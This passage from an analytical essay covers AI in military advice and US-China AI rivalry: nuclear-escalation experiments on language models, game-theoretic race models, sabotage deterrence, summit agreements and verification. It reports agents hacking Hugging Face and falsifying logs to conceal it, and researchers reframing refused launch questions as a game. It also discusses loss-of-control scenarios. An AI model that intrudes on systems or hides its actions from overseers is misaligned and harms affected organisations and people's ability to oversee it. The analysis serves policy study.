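Jensen and colleagues also tested a kind of security framing by adding sentences that said the situation threatened the country's survival and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options more often. Because the researchers always added both ideas, it is unclear which one made the difference. The result still suggests that an official who describes a rivalry as a fight for survival could get more aggressive advice from some models on the same facts.

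Even the language of the question can affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of a conflict between two fictional countries and varied only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

None of these experiments shows what would happen in a real crisis. In the language study, several models refused to answer when researchers asked them directly whether to launch, so the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A model that answers in a game might still refuse a real request. Payne's models played only against one another, so his results don't show whether people in the same position would have been more restrained. Multiple-choice questions can leave out the answer a model would have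 given, and experts may disagree about which answer is right. The experiments also used commercial models, most of which have since been replaced, rather than versions built for the military.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The more realistic danger is that a model influences those humans through the options it shows them and how urgent it makes the situation look.

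### Test results that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be published test results for the versions of models that armed forces use. For each task, such as translating intercepted calls or ranking targets, the Pentagon could report how often the model failed, how often people or older software failed at the same task, and what failure rate it had set as acceptable before the test. It could publish these figures without revealing the test scenarios. Testing the public and military versions of a model side by side would also show whether reducing refusals had made the military version more likely to follow an unlawful order or recommend escalation.

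The dates of tests and deployments matter as much as the scores, because they would show whether a failed test ever delays a system.

From early 2027, the Accord's auditors could provide similar evidence about the companies, but only if they are allowed to report serious failures to someone outside the company they are auditing.

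## Does seeking advantage rule out cooperation?

Critics of the AI race say that governments chasing an advantage give up agreements that would have made both sides safer. Aschenbrenner replies that no such agreement would hold, because each side could win by cheating. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows what must be true for each argument to hold. The diplomacy of 2026 shows how much the United States and China have agreed on while competing.

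### Trust and the size of the prize

Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. The table shows how one of them would score each outcome. The other has the same scores.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back scores 4*p* on average, and racing scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2 + *p*. Holding back does at least as well when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means when *p* is at least two-thirds. A state that puts the chance at 80% should hold back, which scores 3.2 against 2.8 for racing, but one that puts it at 50% should race, which scores 2.5 against 2 for holding back.

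This is a trust dilemma. Both states do best if both hold back, but each will do so only if it expects the other to.

If the score for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing scores 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* for holding back, whatever *p* is. A state should then race even if it is certain that the other will hold back. Both therefore race and score 2 each, although each would have scored 4 if both had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss this prisoner's dilemma and propose that one state's restraint may persuade the other to hold back, but this cannot happen when the states choose independently.

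A smaller increase in the payoff from racing alone also makes restraint harder. If that payoff were 3.5, a state would need to be 80% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, and at 4 it would need to be certain.

Talk of a race can lead a state to race even when nothing about its rival has changed. Officials lower trust when they say that China will cheat on any agreement, and they make winning seem more valuable when they say that the winner will dominate the world. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that President Trump did the second in November, when he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI.) Warnings about the dangers of AI discourage racing, because they make a race between the two countries look worse.

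None of this shows that the talk is false. If China really is racing, an official who says so is correcting a mistake.

### Racing carefully

States and companies can also race with more or less care. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would be equally bad for everyone.

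The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins as long as there is no disaster, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's skill, the leader would like to be safe, but if it is too careful, the other team can overtake it by being less careful. Overtaking is worthwhile for the follower only if the leader's safety level multiplied by the enmity is greater than the leader's lead in skill. The highest safety level the leader can choose without making overtaking worthwhile is therefore its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, that level is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.4 reduces the chance to 60%. Keeping the lead at 0.2 but reducing the enmity to 0.4 reduces it to 50%.

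The model supports both Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead allows time for safety and the critics' argument that hostility makes a race more dangerous. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. This last finding concerns teams that are already racing and learn how close their rivals are. Arms inspectors try to find out whether a rival is racing at all, so the finding doesn't clearly count against that kind of transparency.

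The main objection is that the model assumes a single finish line and one winner who takes everything. If leads fade within months, as Arbel and Tokson argue, or countries are competing in four contests at once, as Kahl says, a team has much less reason to give up safety to finish slightly earlier. The model fits a race to superintelligence better than it fits competition over drones or cloud computing.

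### Why racing might be self-defeating

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind the case for racing: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states know this. They then point out three dangers that follow from the same assumptions:

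- **War.** A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Better security doesn't solve this problem, because a rival that cannot catch up by stealing the technology may see force as its only option.
- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. It could also give a decisive advantage only by improving very quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it.
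- **Concentrated power.** The few people who controlled such a system could overpower their own country as well as its enemies. A democracy might therefore win the race and stop being a democracy.

These dangers make racing less attractive, even for a state that races alone. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative scores, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these scores, a state does better by holding back whenever the chance that the other will hold back is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on an agreement could work even if they were far from perfect.

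But another of the paper's examples requires far more trust. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control of their own, they will build one. They would hold back only if they were more than 90% sure that China would too. This example leaves out war and the concentration of power, so it makes racing look much safer than the paper's scores do.

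The main objection to *The Manhattan Trap* is that its argument depends on both governments believing that racing is very dangerous. An official who is confident that engineers can control superintelligence, and that no rival would dare attack, will prefer winning to mutual restraint, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman show what a government should conclude if it accepts their view of the risks, but not that Washington or Beijing accepts it. Trump's remark suggests that he may not.

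### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a solution that depends less on trust. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training, then openly attack power plants and finally fire missiles at data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can already threaten each other in this way. To keep the threat from causing an accidental war, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

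In the two-state example, sabotage reduces the prize for racing alone. Suppose that prize is 5, but sabotage has a 50% chance of cutting it to 1. Racing alone is then worth 3 on average, which restores the original trust dilemma. The threat of sabotage makes trust useful again, but each state still has to be two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate.

The main objection to this plan is that nobody can say exactly when a rival should strike. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and the decisive advance might be a new algorithm that satellites could not detect. A state that attacked too early could start a war over an ordinary commercial model, and one that waited too long would fail to prevent the advance. Sabotage might also only delay the project, because the researchers would still know how to build the model.

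Experts disagree about whether a state would attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) puts Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme, because they think preventive conflict is likely, and some other researchers at the opposite extreme. If the sceptics are right, the threat of attack will not deter anyone.

### What the United States and China have put in writing

The first formal US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

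Yet that November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House put this in a statement and that an official Chinese summary echoed it. The pledge was narrow and had no means of enforcement, but both governments put it in writing, which makes it a useful standard for judging what Trump and Xi agreed at their three meetings in 2026.

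The first meeting was in Beijing in May, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments. The statements about AI from this meeting all seem to have been spoken. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (Tech Times, 2026) quotes Trump as saying the leaders had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". But *Trump, Xi reached trade, security agreements during their summit in China* (Tekin, 2026), which summarises the White House's written statement, covers aircraft, beef and rare earths and lists no commitment on AI.

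The September summit in Washington produced the firmest results of the year. According to a White House fact sheet, the United States and China had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists the same two agreements. They commit the governments to talk, without setting any limits.

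VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet working by mid-November and that the governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had set out plans for the dialogue on 10 November. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported that the plans included exchanges on how to evaluate advanced models before release and how to preserve human control.

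Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that a Chinese summary of the meeting also promised more cooperation on AI.

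Bessent's meaning is also unclear. In the same interview, he said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A rule covering "any military decisions" might ban a ship's missile defences from firing automatically, while a rule covering only major operations would allow that and much more. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Bessent's claim is much broader than the 2024 nuclear pledge, but there is less evidence that both sides agreed to it.

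### Talking while competing

Competing for advantage did not stop the American and Chinese leaders from talking in the week of the Shenzhen summit. That week, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partner countries had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including from theft and smuggling. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China threatened countermeasures, but Xi still went to the airport to welcome Trump.

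Bessent has argued that an advantage helps cooperation, saying in May that the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China "because we are in the lead". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, similarly said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in America's lead gives him more room to approve talks. If they are right, the talks could be fragile. China's best models are only months behind, and an American government that thought it was losing its lead might become less willing to continue.

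The country that is behind may see cooperation differently. Chris McGuire, who led work on AI policy towards China in Biden's National Security Council, told reporters in May that China's "number-one priority" was catching up and that it had not negotiated in good faith on shared risks. After September's summit, he said the relationship might not be able to produce much more, although dialogue could still help each side understand the dangers (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). McGuire's account of why the earlier talks failed deserves weight because he took part in them, but it gives only the American side. Chinese officials could reply that they had good reason to bring up export controls, which were doing them more immediate harm than runaway AI.

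The incident channel is the best test so far of whether the United States and China can do more than talk. Recent accidents show why they might need it. In the Hugging Face attack, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the platform and tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an agent breached a Chinese power company in the same way, Beijing could mistake the accident for an American attack.

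A phone line alone would not prevent that mistake. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. The White House Accord's monitoring arrangements could supply some of the American information, but they are voluntary.

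Unofficial talks have produced more detailed ideas. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a military hotline and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries don't use the same term for different levels of autonomy. Bessent's changing wording shows why such a definition would help. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

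### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, between the September and November summits, China proposed export controls of its own. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them involving AI, to a list of those that Chinese companies may not export freely. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the proposal would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. It adds that in recent years China has mostly used the list for technologies, such as rare earth processing, that give it leverage over other countries.

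For AI models, the licensing rules would cover core technology trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or the public. To be covered, a model would also need to have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten best on measures such as performance and usage. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and the government would simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

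China's commerce ministry says its draft export controls on AI technology are meant to ensure safety. In Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson warns that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI that writes its own malicious code to attack critical infrastructure. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, confirms that the draft would ban exports of such technology if it met certain thresholds. In May, Bessent gave almost the same reason for wanting a protocol with China. The two governments may therefore be reducing a shared danger without having agreed to do so.

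But safety does not explain everything in the draft. A rule based on a model's world ranking will cover China's most commercially valuable models whether or not they are dangerous, so it looks like an attempt to protect an advantage. The ministry has promised automatic licences for work on international standards and for joint research that uses overseas resources, which leaves some room for cooperation. How it applies these exceptions will reveal more about its aims than the draft does. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, but Akin wrote on 20 November that the scope of the rules was still unsettled.

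### Joint papers and a vote by consensus

Scientists have cooperated much more than their governments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017, the year it published its plan to lead the world in AI, China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American researchers writing about AI safety. It kept that position in every later year with complete figures.

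Those figures stop at 2022, however, so they do not cover the period after the first American chip controls or the Trump administration's declaration of a race for dominance. Most American safety research also has no foreign authors. The figures show that researchers kept cooperating through several years of growing rivalry, but not whether they still cooperate.

Negotiations on autonomous weapons have gone worse. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a week-long UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The agreement left open whether any rules would be legally binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had wanted to start negotiating rules straight away. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports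 that around 100 countries supported regulating weapons with little or no human oversight, while large arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed such regulation.

This is evidence for the critics, since some of the countries with the most to gain from these weapons were the least willing to accept limits. But the conference works by consensus, so one unwilling country can block everyone else. The outcome is weak evidence of what the United States and China could agree between themselves, particularly as campaigners mostly blamed Russia for obstructing the talks.

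### Safety work that rivals can share

Some safety research would be risky to share with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues describe four problems. Joint work could make AI more capable in general, help the rival more than one's own side, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using people's ratings of their answers, is an example of the first problem because it began partly as a safety technique but also made models more useful.

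Bucknall and colleagues conclude that two areas may be particularly suitable for cooperation: research on how to verify what other countries are doing with AI, and shared protocols. Both mostly help countries check and coordinate their work, and do less to make models more powerful. Verification also benefits from joint design, because a government would not trust an inspection tool that its rival had built alone.

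The exchange on model testing that Bessent has proposed could be safe or dangerous, depending on which tests the two countries discuss. They could compare ways of checking whether an agent stays within its instructions, or of preventing a model from recognising that it is being tested, without giving away much of military value. They should be far more careful with tests for biological or nuclear weapons knowledge, because a good test reveals what its designers know about making the weapons.

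The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and verification during the Cold War, even while competing intensely. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Later, the two countries ran a Joint Verification Experiment to develop methods for checking compliance with nuclear agreements.

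### Restraint that others can check

A state that wants its rival to hold back has to convince the rival that it will hold back too. Patell and Guest examine a difficult version of this problem, in which the United States might gain a decisive strategic advantage and wants to reassure other countries that it would not use AI to destroy them. One option is "tying hands", or making a promise that would harm the state if it broke it. For example, a president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation.

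Such a promise could fail. If superintelligence made the United States far more powerful, its leaders might accept a damaged reputation in exchange for world dominance. American voters might not punish a leader who broke a promise to a rival if the country gained from it. A later president might also have different aims.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make an attack difficult or impossible whatever a future government wanted. These would be more convincing but much harder to devise. They add that a promise might not need to be perfect, because a rival that already doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether America would use one, may need only a little more reassurance to decide against war.

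Katzke and Futerman suggest that each side verify an agreement not to build superintelligence by looking for the very large data centres needed to build it. Satellites can detect construction on that scale. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring features built into chips could provide further evidence, so a cheat would have to defeat several methods at once.

Inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying without exposing its other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on political scientists who think this trade-off is a major reason why arms control is rare. The trade-off is easiest to manage when inspectors can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition, and that arms control for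 it is unlikely to succeed. They think a superintelligence project would meet both because it would be separate from ordinary AI.

That now looks optimistic. Private companies are building enormous data centres to train and run commercial models, and the Pentagon uses models from the same companies on its classified networks. Satellite images could show the buildings but not whether the computers inside were answering customers' questions or training a superintelligence. Keeping military work in separate data centres would help, since inspectors could visit a commercial site without seeing defence secrets. The US Army's plan to take computing power from commercial data centres on its bases could make this harder.

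Restraint would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as a sign of American state power. An American promise that bound only the Pentagon might therefore not reassure the Chinese government. A limit on the computing power anyone could use to train a single model would be more convincing, if both countries could verify it, because it would apply to companies and the government alike.

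### Signs that rivalry and cooperation can coexist

If one government used the incident channel to admit an embarrassing accident, and the other accepted the explanation instead of retaliating, that would be better evidence of cooperation than more summits and statements, which are easy to produce and so prove little. The evidence would be stronger still if both countries kept their export controls during this exchange, because it would show that cooperation did not depend on a general improvement in relations.

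Putting the November understanding in writing would also help, if both governments published the same text and defined which military decisions need a human. Joint trials of inspection methods at a commercial data centre would go further, since each country would have to let the other see something it would rather keep private.

The talks should also continue through setbacks. If China suspended them in response to the next round of chip controls, or the United States lost interest once a Chinese model took the lead, critics would have good evidence that competition for advantage crowds out cooperation. If the talks kept working through both events, defenders of the race could no longer claim that rivals cannot make agreements on AI, nor could critics claim that rivals must stop competing first.
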